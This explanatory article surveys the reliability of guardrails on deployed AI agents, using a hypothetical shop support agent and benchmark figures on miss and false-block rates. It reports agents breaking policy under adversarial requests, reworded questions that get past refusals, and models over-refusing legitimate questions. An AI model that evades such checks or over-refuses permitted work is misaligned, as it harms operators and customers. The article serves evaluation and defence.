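# How reliable are content filters and action constraints in deployed AI agents?

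## What guardrails check and the two ways they err

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools as well as write text. A tool is a software function that does something such as look up a record, send an email, run a shell command or move money. Companies use agents for customer service, programming and office work, and restrict them with guardrails. A guardrail is any check outside the agent's model that can block, change or escalate (pass to a person) what the agent says or does. Guardrails that check text are called content filters, and those that determine whether a tool may run are called action constraints. Both enforce a policy, which is the operator's written statement of what the agent may say and do. Both err in two ways, by allowing things the policy forbids and by blocking things it permits.

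Suppose an online shop has a support agent with three tools, for looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending email. Under the shop's policy, the agent answers only questions about orders and returns. Customers have 30 days to return goods, but final-sale goods can't be returned. The agent may refund up to $200 by itself, and a staff member must approve anything larger. τ-bench, one of the benchmarks in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), tests agents on very similar work. It includes a simulated retailer where the agent handles orders, returns and refunds under written rules. Agents there fail in ordinary ways: they give wrong information, break policies, leave transactions unfinished and misread requests.

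### From message to reply

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The program that runs the agent, called the harness, combines the message with the shop's instructions, the earlier conversation and a description of each tool, and sends this to the model as a prompt. The model then either writes a final reply or requests a tool call, as *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Here it requests an order look-up. The harness runs the look-up, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The model then requests a refund, and the harness issues it. On the third query, the model writes that the money is on its way, and that message ends the turn. A turn can include hundreds of tool calls (Bolin, 2026), but the customer reads only the last message.

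According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It outputs a structured request, with a tool's name and a set of arguments, and other code carries it out, so whoever writes that code can check the request before running it. For web search and a few other tools, though, Anthropic's own servers run the call and have usually finished by the time the operator's program receives any record of it, so the operator can't add its own check before the call runs.

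### Where a check can sit

Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building agents, lists four positions for checks: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. In the shop, the input check examines the customer's message before it reaches the model. The tool-call check examines the requested refund before the harness issues it. The tool-response check examines the order record before it enters the prompt, and could remove another customer's address, for example. The output check examines the reply before the customer reads it. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open format for declaring such checks, has eight positions. The extra four cover start-up, shutdown and the moments just before and after each query to the model.

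Operators can easily leave a position unchecked without noticing. In Foundry, a guardrail assigned to an agent fully replaces the one on the underlying model, so an agent whose guardrail checks only input and output for violent content sends and receives tool data unscanned. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes similar gaps when several agents share a job. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that writes the final reply. If a shop's front-desk agent hands refunds to a second agent, no input guardrail runs for the second agent. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect. An input check can also run in parallel with the agent to save time, but the agent may then start work before the check finishes.

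A content filter checks text, either the user's message or the agent's reply, and can block it. A filter on the reply runs after every tool call in the turn, so blocking the reply doesn't reverse a refund the harness has already issued. An action constraint checks a tool call, along with any context the harness supplies, such as the customer's identity or earlier calls in the conversation, and can block the call. In Microsoft's worked example, an email agent may not write to anyone outside the company. The constraint reads the recipient's address from the call's arguments and denies the call if the address is external.

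A guardrail can stop a call without rejecting it for good. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) defines four verdicts: allow, warn, block and review. Only allow and warn let the call run, while review passes it to a person or a second policy. The shop's $200 limit works this way. In OpenAI's software for building agents, the run pauses at a call that needs review, and the program can save its state. Once a person has decided, the run resumes from the same point.

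The damage a wrong call does depends on the tool. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes how τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, separates read-only tools from tools that change data. The shop's order look-up is read-only, so a mistaken look-up doesn't change the shop's records, though it can still expose a customer's details. A mistaken refund or email takes effect at once.

### Three failures with no harmful language

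A customer asks the shop's agent to finish a Python exercise, and the agent writes a correct program. Another customer asks about a clearance jacket, and the agent politely tells her that she can return it within 30 days, even though the jacket was final sale. (Air Canada's chatbot and the support bot of the software company Cursor both told customers about policies that their companies did not have.) A third customer, who has two recent orders, asks for a refund on a faulty lamp, and the agent refunds $180 on the wrong order.

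Foundry's filters for harmful content cover hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence. None of these categories covers the program, the reply about the jacket or the refund, so all three failures would pass even if the shop set all four filters to their strictest level. The $200 limit would not stop the $180 lamp refund either.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy violation as a tool call that uses a forbidden tool, fails a condition on its arguments or on the state of the system, or touches a resource outside the permitted set. The lamp refund is a violation of the third kind. The shop permits the refund tool and the amount meets its condition, but the order is the wrong one. The call alone doesn't show this, because its tool name, order number and amount would look the same whichever order the customer meant. The fact needed to judge the refund is in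 the conversation, while the one needed for the jacket is in the product database.

A check can't reliably judge whether an action breaks a policy without the facts the policy depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested models on tasks where those facts were missing from their input. Each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. The benchmark left the facts out on purpose, so these results don't measure how often such facts are missing in real deployments. They do suggest that using a more capable model is a poor substitute for supplying the missing facts.

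The homework request needs a different remedy, a filter that compares requests with the agent's purpose. OpenAI's guide gives an example in which a second model screens requests to a customer-support agent. The second model is instructed to detect requests for help with maths homework, and the run stops if it detects one. Read literally, those instructions cover only maths, so they would let the Python exercise through.

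### Instructions in the prompt and checks outside the model

The easiest way to apply a policy is to write it into the agent's prompt. A prompt shifts what the model is likely to produce. It can request a behaviour but cannot guarantee it, as Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) write in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*. Microsoft likewise explains that the instruction sits in the same stream as the user's messages and the tools' results, and that nothing enforces it.

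Agents can comply poorly with a rule even when it is trivial and nobody is attacking them. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 86 programming tasks by adding one line to the instruction file that a coding agent loads at the start of each session. The line told the agent to put a fixed comment under the opening line of every Python function it added or changed. Claude Opus 5 complied 78.0% of the time when the line was a direct order and 64.2% when it began with "if". Claude Sonnet 5 complied 71.6% of the time with the direct order and 17.3% with a version that began with "never". Two open-weight models stayed below 21% under every wording. These percentages do not carry over to a shop's refund rules, because adding a comment is a very different task and the scoring was strict, with one missed function failing the whole session. The sensitivity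 to wording is harder to dismiss, because most written policies use "if" and "never" often.

Shang and colleagues tested policies closer to the shop's, such as caps on amounts and bans on touching other people's records, using requests designed to lead an agent into a violation. With no policy in its prompt, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 carried out a violating call in 98.5% of those episodes (an episode is one complete task). With the policy in the prompt, the figure fell to 14.8%, and the agent also refused 8.8% of legitimate requests. This violation rate would presumably be lower among ordinary customers, who do not set out to produce violations.

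A check outside the model applies even when the model doesn't follow its prompt. If the harness compares every refund with the limit, it sends a $250 refund to a person each time the model requests one. But the check can still be wrong, especially when it is itself a model, called a judge, that scores a text or an action against a policy. Shang and colleagues gave several judges a fixed set of tool calls from the same kind of episode. Claude Haiku 4.5 let a violation through in 10.5% of the violating episodes, slightly better than the prompted agent had done on its own. PolicyGuard-4B, a small model trained for this task, let one through in 32.5%. The comparison is rough because the prompted agent could revise its plans and the judges could not, but it shows that moving a check outside the model does not by itself make the check accurate.

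### Miss rate and false-block rate

Two numbers describe how accurate a check is. The miss rate is the share of violations that the check lets through. The false-block rate is the share of permitted texts or actions that it stops. They have different denominators:

miss rate = violations let through ÷ all violations

false-block rate = permitted items stopped ÷ all permitted items

Many checks assign a score and stop everything that scores at or above a threshold the operator picks. For example, the shop might put a content filter on the agent's replies that scores each one from 0 (surely permitted) to 100 (surely a violation), and a member of staff might label ten replies by hand.

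| Reply | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Solution to the Python homework | Violation | 92 |
| Advice on income tax | Violation | 78 |
| Confirmation that a returned Python textbook has arrived | Permitted | 60 |
| Promise of 60 days for returns | Violation | 55 |
| Correct explanation that final-sale goods cannot come back | Permitted | 40 |
| Claim that the final-sale jacket can come back | Violation | 35 |
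| Statement of the 30-day return period | Permitted | 20 |
| Confirmation of a $40 refund | Permitted | 12 |
| Delivery date | Permitted | 8 |
| Directions for printing a return label | Permitted | 5 |

With the threshold at 70, the filter blocks the homework and the tax advice but misses the other two of the four violations. It blocks none of the six permitted replies, so its miss rate is 50% and its false-block rate is 0%. At 50, it also catches the 60-day promise but blocks the textbook message, which is permitted, so the miss rate falls to 25% and the false-block rate rises to 17%. At 30, it catches every violation but blocks two permitted replies, so the rates are 0% and 33%. Each of these pairs of rates is an operating point. Ten replies are far too few to estimate either rate for a real filter.

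No threshold brings both error rates to zero, because the textbook message scores higher than two of the violations. To do that, the shop would need a filter that ranks the replies differently. The lamp refund isn't in the table because a filter on replies never receives it.

Shang and colleagues report the same trade-off on real output. Their judge, the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, rated each tool call from 0 (pass) to 4 (block), with 2 meaning that someone should verify the call. When only a 4 stopped a call, violations got through in 19.6% of violating episodes, and the judge blocked 3.6% of harmless ones. When they rescored the same ratings with 2 or higher counting as a block, misses fell to 3.2% and false blocks rose to 14.6%. Further training on examples of violating and compliant calls slightly lowered both rates under the stricter rule, to 3.0% and 12.5%, which a change of threshold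 alone could not have done.

Products often present the threshold as a named setting. *FlexGuard* (2026), a moderation model that scores content from 0 to 100, sets the threshold at 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. Foundry's settings are easy to misread because "Low" flags content of low severity or higher, and so stops the most content, yet Microsoft's table labels it "least restrictive".

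Some checks give operators little room to adjust the blocking threshold because nearly all their scores are at the extremes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a judge that reasons in text before its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were zero or one. When held to a false-block rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch violations. Choosing the threshold carefully can help considerably when scores are more spread out. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), setting the threshold from fresh examples of legitimate traffic cut the false-block rate of a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4 from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the miss rate rose by 6.3 percentage points.

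Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. A missed homework request wastes a little computing time, while a filter that often stops honest questions about returns defeats the purpose of having the agent, so the shop can set a loose threshold for off-topic replies. The refund tool should be much stricter, because a bad refund that the check misses costs $180, while a valid one that it wrongly stops can go to a member of staff, who approves it an hour later.

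## Content filters: harm categories and written policies

A threshold helps only with violations that the filter scores. Most ready-made content filters score a fixed list of harms, such as hate or violence, which their developers chose before training. A newer kind takes the operator's own policy as input and checks each text against it. The shop could use either kind or both, but the two kinds fail in different ways.

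### How a harm-category filter decides

The harms a content filter detects depend on its list of categories. Google's ShieldGemma has four: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate, and harassment. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares 18 guardrail models, uses nine, including hate speech, cybersecurity, and reckless advice on finance, medicine or law.

The harness then sends the filter the text to check. It sends a customer's message alone, but it normally sends a reply together with the customer's message, because nobody can tell whether "Yes, two at a time is fine" is harmful without knowing the question. The harness doesn't include the shop's policy or product records.

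The filter outputs a label or a score. Meta's Llama Guard writes a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", while Octopus, from Alibaba, adds a numerical score and an explanation. If a model gives only a label, the operator can often use the probability the model assigned to "unsafe" as a score and set a threshold on it.

When the filter flags a text, the harness can replace it with a stock message, pass it to a person or ask the agent's model to try again. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes a filter built to help the model try again. It explains which rule a reply broke, and the model uses the explanation to write a new reply. An operator's options also depend on how fast the filter runs. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on its gpt-oss-safeguard models explains that OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content worth checking, and a slower model judges only that content. In some cases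 the slower model runs in the background so that users don't have to wait. If the shop ran its filter in the background, a customer could read a false promise about returns before the check finished.

### Error rates on harmful content

Wu and colleagues collected 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The safe ones come from real conversations, and the unsafe ones include disguised attacks. Four models answered them, two of which would no longer refuse harmful requests because of edits to their weights. This gave 5,000 sets of a prompt, a reasoning trace (the working that some models write out before they answer) and a final reply. Three other models labelled every text by majority vote, so some labels are probably wrong. The filters with the best balance between the two errors did as follows:

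| Text judged | Filter | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | PolyGuard-8B | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning trace | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| Final reply | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 10.6% | 14.8% |

Among the others, Llama Guard 2 and both sizes of ShieldGemma had much higher false-block rates than miss rates, while miss rates were much higher for Llama Guard 1 and 4, the larger Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, NemotronGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

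Much of the research on filters reports a single figure, F1, which hides this difference. It combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are violations, with recall, the share of violations that the filter catches (100% minus the miss rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On final replies, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 score of 63.4% and Llama Guard 4 had 62.9%, though one blocks too much and the other too little. A filter that flagged every reply in the benchmark would have scored about 62%. F1 always lies between precision and recall, so it gives rough bounds on the errors of the filters at the extremes. Llama Guard 1 had lower recall than precision, so its F1 of 34.7% means it missed at least 65% of the unsafe replies. ShieldGemma-9B's F1 of 57.9% implies it blocked about 40% or more of the safe ones.

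None of these rates would carry over to the shop, because almost half of the replies in TRACE are unsafe. Many of the safe ones are presumably refusals of harmful requests, which look more suspicious than a delivery date. Filters do better on everyday text. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that can judge text, images, audio and, in most cases, video. The models blocked an average of 10% of harmless questions from TruthfulQA, a general-knowledge question set, and the best model blocked 1%.

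### Sensitivity to surface wording

A filter can block harmless text because it resembles text that the filter learned to block. Wang and colleagues tested this with harmless queries that paired images, recordings and videos with instructions common in attacks, such as a request to list the steps of an activity. MultiGuard, a dedicated guardrail model, passed every ordinary query from the collection that supplied the images but blocked 84% of the queries with attack-style instructions. Across the models, the average false-block rate on images was 17% with the ordinary questions and 46% with the attack-style instructions. OmniGuard, another dedicated guardrail, blocked only 2% to 3%, so the error isn't inevitable.

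In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the whole input with a blank of the same length. MultiGuard still flagged 90% of the blanked texts as unsafe, and the small general-purpose model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged all of them, so a high catch rate from either model is weak evidence that it can recognise harm. OmniGuard and several larger general-purpose models flagged none of the blanked texts.

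The wording test always included an image, a recording or a video, so it's weaker evidence about a shop's text-only filter, but similar mistakes occur in text alone. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *SafePyramid* that when models misjudge conversations, they have often matched keywords without checking who made a claim or whether the speaker denied it. GPT-5.5 sometimes attributed statements to the chatbot that the chatbot had only quoted or rejected. The shop's filter could make this mistake whenever the agent corrects a customer, because "We don't offer 60 days for returns" contains the same phrase as the false promise that the filter should stop.

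### Filters that take a written policy

A fixed list of harms wouldn't include the shop's rule on final-sale goods. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of open-weight models that judge text against whatever policy the operator supplies. According to *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, the policy becomes the system message, the standing instructions at the top of the prompt. The model reasons in writing about the text and ends with the word VIOLATION or SAFE. The operator can change what the filter blocks by editing the policy, without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach when the subject is too subtle for small classifiers, when the operator has too few examples to train one, or when explaining a label matters more than producing it quickly.

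In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of filter on DynaBench, 543 conversations that each come with their own written rules. Qwen3Guard-8B, which has a fixed list of harms, caught 2.25% of the violations and never blocked a compliant conversation. DynaGuard-8B, which takes the rules as input, caught 68.9% and blocked about 9% of compliant conversations, calculated from the published figures. Qwen3Guard's low catch rate is less bad than it looks, because many of the rules have nothing to do with harm (Zhang and colleagues cite "Never use emojis" as an example). The same is true of most of the shop's rules, though, so the result is still relevant to the shop.

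The accuracy of these filters depends heavily on which policies a test uses. DynaGuard-8B, which came out together with the DynaBench test, judged 80.1% of DynaBench's conversations correctly. It scored 64.1% on AdaptiveSafety, a test that Feng and colleagues built from records of agents at work. Their own filter, AdaGuard-4B, scored 89.3% on AdaptiveSafety and 71.8% on DynaBench. A filter will probably do worse on an operator's own policy than on its developer's benchmark.

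### Several rules at once

A real policy has many rules, and errors accumulate across them. OpenAI tested its models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model judged the text correctly under every policy. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was right 46.3% of the time, the reasoning version of GPT-5 43.2%, and an internal OpenAI model, which scored highest, 52.2%. Accuracy on each policy could be much higher than these scores. A filter that judged each of ten policies correctly 92.6% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 46% of the time. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies each test included, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

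Zhang and colleagues wrote three policies of increasing difficulty for each of 1,000 conversations and asked models to name every rule that the conversation broke. The simplest policies had about 16 rules that the models could check separately. The next had about 29 and included exceptions, which waive another rule, and conditions, which make one stricter. The hardest had about 33 and used invented concepts defined in the policy, so that models couldn't rely on familiar ideas of harm. The table gives the share of conversations for which the answer was completely right.

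| Policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| With invented concepts | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

A filter that only has to stop a bad reply doesn't need to identify every broken rule. The conversations broke five to seven rules each on average, and correctly detecting one would be enough to block the reply. The full list matters more when different rules call for different responses, such as when the shop wants to block tax advice but refer a disputed return to staff.

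The drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is more worrying, because nearly every business policy has exceptions. The shop's rule that final-sale goods can't be returned is an exception to its 30-day rule. Models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, although the rest of the conversation showed that the exception didn't apply. Judging one rule at a time recovered most of the loss for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. But Zhang and colleagues had organised the relevant parts of the policy for each rule in advance, and an operator would have to do the same.

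### Why violations get through

Qwen3Guard missed most of the violations it failed to catch on DynaBench because they fit no category on its list. A longer list wouldn't solve the problem, because the same act can break one operator's rules and satisfy another's. Feng and colleagues give an example with two versions, in which an agent sends a document. The request, the tool call and the delivery are identical in both, so whether the agent did wrong depends only on the operator's policy.

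In other cases the category exists but its boundary is unclear. Four of the strongest models in Omni-UBench averaged 90% accuracy on plainly unsafe material such as fraud, 73% on unlicensed professional advice, and 55% on other sensitive topics, such as ethics and politics. In examples from Wu and colleagues, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b wrongly flagged a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice and wrongly passed crude sexual material because it was framed as comic fiction. Sharper definitions help with cases like these, while more reasoning helps mainly when the policy is complicated. When Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.5 reason for longer, its results barely changed on separate rules, but a looser score that accepts near-complete answers rose by 5.5 points on policies with exceptions and by 14.5 points on those with invented concepts.

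Neither remedy works when the text lacks the facts the rule depends on. Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, built a filter that answers a separate question for each rule with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". "Not applicable" covers both rules whose conditions never arose and rules for which the record has too little information to answer. They note that an operator can ignore the first kind but may want to send the second to a person. A filter that can only write VIOLATION or SAFE has to pick one even when it has no basis for choosing.

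The shop's three failures would get past a harm-category filter even if it used the wider list in TRACE. The closest category on that list covers inaccurate advice in critical fields such as finance, medicine and law, which doesn't include the return period for a jacket.

A filter with the shop's policy should catch the Python exercise, because a program plainly has nothing to do with orders or returns. (A topic classifier, trained only to recognise off-topic requests, could do this job too.)

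The clearance jacket is a harder case because the reply matches the policy's rule for ordinary goods. A filter that receives only the policy and the conversation will probably pass the reply. If the harness adds the product record, the filter has the information it needs but must still apply the exception correctly. A groundedness check, which compares a reply with source text, also depends on that record.

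The lamp refund passes both filters. A reply such as "I've refunded $180 to your card" breaks no rule in the policy. A filter with access to the order records and the whole conversation might detect that the refund was for the wrong order, but only after it had been issued.

### Where each kind works well

Despite these three failures, harm-category filters are useful to a shop. Some customers send abuse or threats, and some write about harming themselves. A ready-made filter already covers these messages, which the shop would struggle to define in its own policy. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests training one for more complex risks.

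Much depends on how the shop writes its own rules. Pitis and colleagues advise turning each rule into questions that a person could answer from the record alone. Asking whether a reply complies with all the relevant regulations is too broad, but asking whether it cites the regulation it applies is narrow enough. The shop could replace "handle returns correctly" with "Is every return period in the reply 30 days?" and "Does the attached product record allow a return for every item the reply says can come back?" Writing the second question also shows the shop that the harness must attach the product record.

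The filter processes the conversation once and then answers all the questions in parallel. On one data-centre chip, it checked 1,000 questions against a conversation of about 4,000 tokens in 1.8 seconds. After training on DynaBench's own examples, it reached an F1 of 88.5% on that benchmark and ranked the broken rule first in 97.6% of the violating conversations. When it passed the three rules it rated most likely to be broken to a larger model, Gemma 4 26B, the combined F1 was 94.6%, compared with 92.2% when the larger model judged every rule alone.

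Splitting rules into questions can also make a filter perform worse. The same Gemma model's score fell from 92.2% to 80.7% when it used the questions instead of the original rules, possibly because more questions give more chances for a false alarm. An operator who rewrites a policy this way should test both versions with the filter that will use them.

The most realistic test that Pitis and colleagues ran used 50 real phone calls about insurance benefits. Even after training on similar synthetic calls, their filters marked 19% to 26% of the violations as compliant. The filters usually assigned high confidence to these errors, so sending only uncertain cases to a person would catch few of them. Pitis and colleagues recommend such filters for monitoring and for deciding what a person should review, but advise against relying on them alone to enforce a policy.

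## Topic limits and off-topic requests

The Python exercise is an off-topic request, meaning one outside the purpose the operator set, whether or not it is harmful. Operators can tell the agent's model to refuse such requests, or put a separate classifier in front of the model.

### Two ways to keep an agent on topic

The shop can set topic limits in a few lines of the system prompt. It might write that the agent handles only orders and returns, and supply a sentence for declining anything else. The model then decides whether a request is on topic as part of writing its reply. This takes almost no extra computation, and the model can use the whole conversation to work out that "What about the other one?" refers to a lamp. But the model may not follow the instruction, as with any rule in a prompt.

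A classifier takes the request and a statement of the agent's purpose, and outputs the probability that the request falls outside that purpose. If the probability is above a threshold, the harness sends a stock refusal without querying the agent's model. The shop can move the threshold or retrain the classifier without changing the agent. But if the classifier receives only the latest message, it can't determine what "the other one" refers to.

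### A classifier trained before launch

Training a classifier usually takes real requests, which an operator doesn't have before launch. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) had a language model write the examples instead. They developed the method at Singapore's Government Technology Agency.

Chua and colleagues began by defining off-topic requests and listing awkward cases, such as very short or multilingual messages. They then used GPT-4o to write system prompts for many imaginary applications, along with on-topic and off-topic user messages for each. This produced more than two million pairs of system prompt and user message, half of them off topic. They trained classifiers on a small part of this data. Because every example includes a system prompt, the classifier learns whether a message fits a stated purpose. In principle,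 the shop could supply its own system prompt and use the classifier without retraining.

Chua and colleagues trained two versions. The cross-encoder processes the system prompt and the message as one text, while the bi-encoder converts each into numbers separately and then compares them. The table gives results on about 17,000 prompt-message pairs, also written by GPT-4o. The error rates are approximate because they were calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming that exactly half the pairs were off-topic.

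| Method | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | 1% | 1% |
| Bi-encoder | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify the message | 1% | 5% |
| GPT-4o, told in its prompt to refuse | 3% | 6% |
| Similarity in meaning between the two texts | 58% | 1% |

Simply instructing GPT-4o worked quite well here, and the cross-encoder's main advantage was fewer false blocks. The cross-encoder takes about 0.03 seconds per pair on a modest data-centre chip. The classifiers also catch some harmful requests, because a request for help with a crime is off-topic for nearly any business. When Chua and colleagues paired harmful requests from the HarmBench collection with random system prompts, the bi-encoder flagged 99% of them.

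Real customers' messages would probably produce more errors than these rates indicate. When a different model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the test pairs, the cross-encoder's miss rate rose from 1% to 6%. Real messages may differ from GPT-4o's even more than Llama's did, and Chua and colleagues recommend retraining on real messages once the system is live. They worked mainly in English and left multi-turn conversations for future work. The agency has used the classifier internally since September 2024, usually with a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, but the published error rates come from test sets, not from that use.

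Filters that accept a written policy have since made the approach more general, because the policy can include a rule that limits the agent to its purpose. A later benchmark, OffTopicEval, tests how well models stay on topic when they have only a system prompt.

### How often models leave their topic

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) define an agent in *OffTopicEval* as a model with a system prompt that gives it a job. They wrote 21 such prompts, including ones for a bank's help assistant, a travel-booking assistant and an HR assistant. Each prompt lists what the agent may do and what it must refuse, and includes a sentence to use when declining. They then tested 20 open-weight models in these roles.

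GPT-5 wrote 50 legitimate questions for each agent, and three people checked that all of them were within the agent's purpose. The off-topic questions were 3,351 short multiple-choice items from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on subjects from anatomy to international law. Lei and colleagues asked each one in its plain form and again after a language model had reworded it to look like a routine task in the agent's field. The rewording was meant to get past refusals, so those results apply to users deliberately trying to get an answer. The plain questions are closer to what happens when a customer casually asks a shop's agent for homework help.

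In English, the 12 models in the main comparison refused an average of 12% of legitimate questions. They answered 30% of the plain off-topic questions and 74% of the reworded ones. The paper's introduction gives average miss rates (the share of off-topic questions answered) of 12.24% and 70.72%, but those numbers fit only the three large models named just before them. Those three answered 12.24% of the plain off-topic questions and about 83% of the reworded ones. The 70.72 figure is how far their refusal rate fell, in percentage points, after rewording.

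The averages varied widely between models. Mistral 24B (24 billion parameters) answered 0.1% of plain questions, and Llama-3.1 8B answered 75%. Refusals also depended on the agent's role. Llama-3.3 70B refused 69% of the reworded questions as the HR assistant but averaged 4% across all 21 roles.

Models often refused fewer off-topic requests when they reasoned before answering. Lei and colleagues tested seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-3 with and without reasoning, and average refusals of plain off-topic questions fell from about 74% without reasoning to 50% with it, although the average without reasoning also includes an eighth, larger model. They suggest that a model's reasoning may produce justifications for accepting the request. The 4B and 30B models refused more with reasoning, and the 30B model refused 99.5% of plain questions and 93% of reworded ones. At these two sizes, the reasoning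 version was a separately released model, while at the other five it was the same model in a different mode, so training may matter more than reasoning itself.

The benchmark mostly avoids borderline requests. An exam question about anatomy is clearly off-topic for a bank's help desk, and the annotators replaced any legitimate question that one of them thought was out of scope. A shop's customers will ask borderline questions, such as whether a lamp is bright enough for a desk or how to descale a kettle. Models may well make more mistakes on these, both by refusing legitimate questions and by answering off-topic ones.

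### What a single score hides

Lei and colleagues combine the results into one score, the harmonic mean of A, the percentage of legitimate questions the model accepted, and R, the average of its two refusal rates on off-topic questions:

score = 2 × A × R ÷ (A + R)

Qwen-3 235B accepted 99.05% of legitimate questions. It refused 99.32% of plain off-topic questions and 28.70% of reworded ones, so its average refusal rate, R, is (99.32 + 28.70) ÷ 2 = 64.01%. The score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and R, which is 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 ÷ (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model that refuses everything or accepts everything scores zero.

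Mistral 24B scored slightly higher, at 79.96, but it refused 26.86% of legitimate questions, compared with 0.95% for Qwen. Both models refused nearly all plain off-topic questions. Mistral's higher score comes from reworded off-topic questions, of which it refused 76.44%. A shop whose customers rarely disguise their requests would be much better off with Qwen. The score doesn't reflect this because it weights plain and reworded questions equally, whatever their share of real traffic.

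Results in other languages also need careful interpretation. The 12 models refused more reworded questions in Hindi than in English (44% versus 26%), but they also refused more legitimate questions (19% versus 12%). Mistral 24B refused 51% of legitimate questions in Hindi.

### Closed models

Lei and colleagues also tested six closed models, which only their developers can run or modify, on the English questions.

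| Model | Legitimate questions refused | Plain off-topic questions answered | Reworded questions answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0% | 5% | 5% | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 0% | 1% | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 2% | 37% | 89.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3% | 1% | 63% | 79.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 2% | 7% | 77.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 92% | 22% | 60.05 |

The two best models handled even the reworded questions well, so the failures of the open-weight models don't reflect a limit of the technology. The smaller and cheaper models, which a shop might choose for customer service, did much worse and failed in different ways. Lei and colleagues caution that a high score isn't proof of safety. They show GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model each answering an off-topic coding question after further rewording, but one example per model isn't enough to estimate how often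 this happens. All the models in OffTopicEval date from 2025 or earlier, so its rates are a poor guide to the models that operators use now.

### Changing the prompt

The content of the system prompt greatly affects how often an agent refuses off-topic questions. Lei and colleagues divided their prompts into eight parts and added them one at a time. With only the first part, a description of the agent's role, Llama-3.3 70B refused 18% of plain off-topic questions. It refused 85% with six parts and 71% with all eight. The rate rose most when they added the fifth part, which in the published examples contains instructions to resist attempts to change the agent's rules and to discard off-topic requests. Longer prompts also made some models refuse more legitimate questions. Mistral 24B refused 9% of these with one part and 28% with eight.

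Lei and colleagues also tried adding an instruction after the user's question, where the model processes it just before answering. One version, P-ground, tells the model to forget the text above and focus on its system prompt. The other, Q-ground, tells it to first reduce the question to its simplest form. Both also make the model first state whether it will answer, which may account for some of the effect. The table shows error rates in English before and after P-ground.

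| Model | Legitimate questions refused | Plain off-topic questions answered | Reworded questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0% → 2% | 30% → 2% | 96% → 15% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 15% → 14% | 18% → 0% | 76% → 3% |
| GPT-5 | 1% → 2% | 2% → 1% | 37% → 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3% → 43% | 1% → 0% | 63% → 6% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 26% → 63% | 6% → 3% | 82% → 31% |

Adding one instruction, called P-ground, fixed most of the problem for Llama-3.3 70B and raised its score by 41 points, but the same instruction made agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma-3 27B nearly useless to honest customers. The effect also varies by language, as P-ground raised Mistral 24B's score in English but made it refuse 81% of legitimate questions in Hindi.

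Q-ground usually had milder effects. It raised Llama-3.3 70B's score by 23 points, and with it Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 18% of legitimate questions instead of 43%. But it lowered Gemma-3 27B's score by 6 points, because that model answered many more plain off-topic questions. Either instruction takes a minute to add, but an operator needs to test it on legitimate requests in every language its customers use before relying on it.

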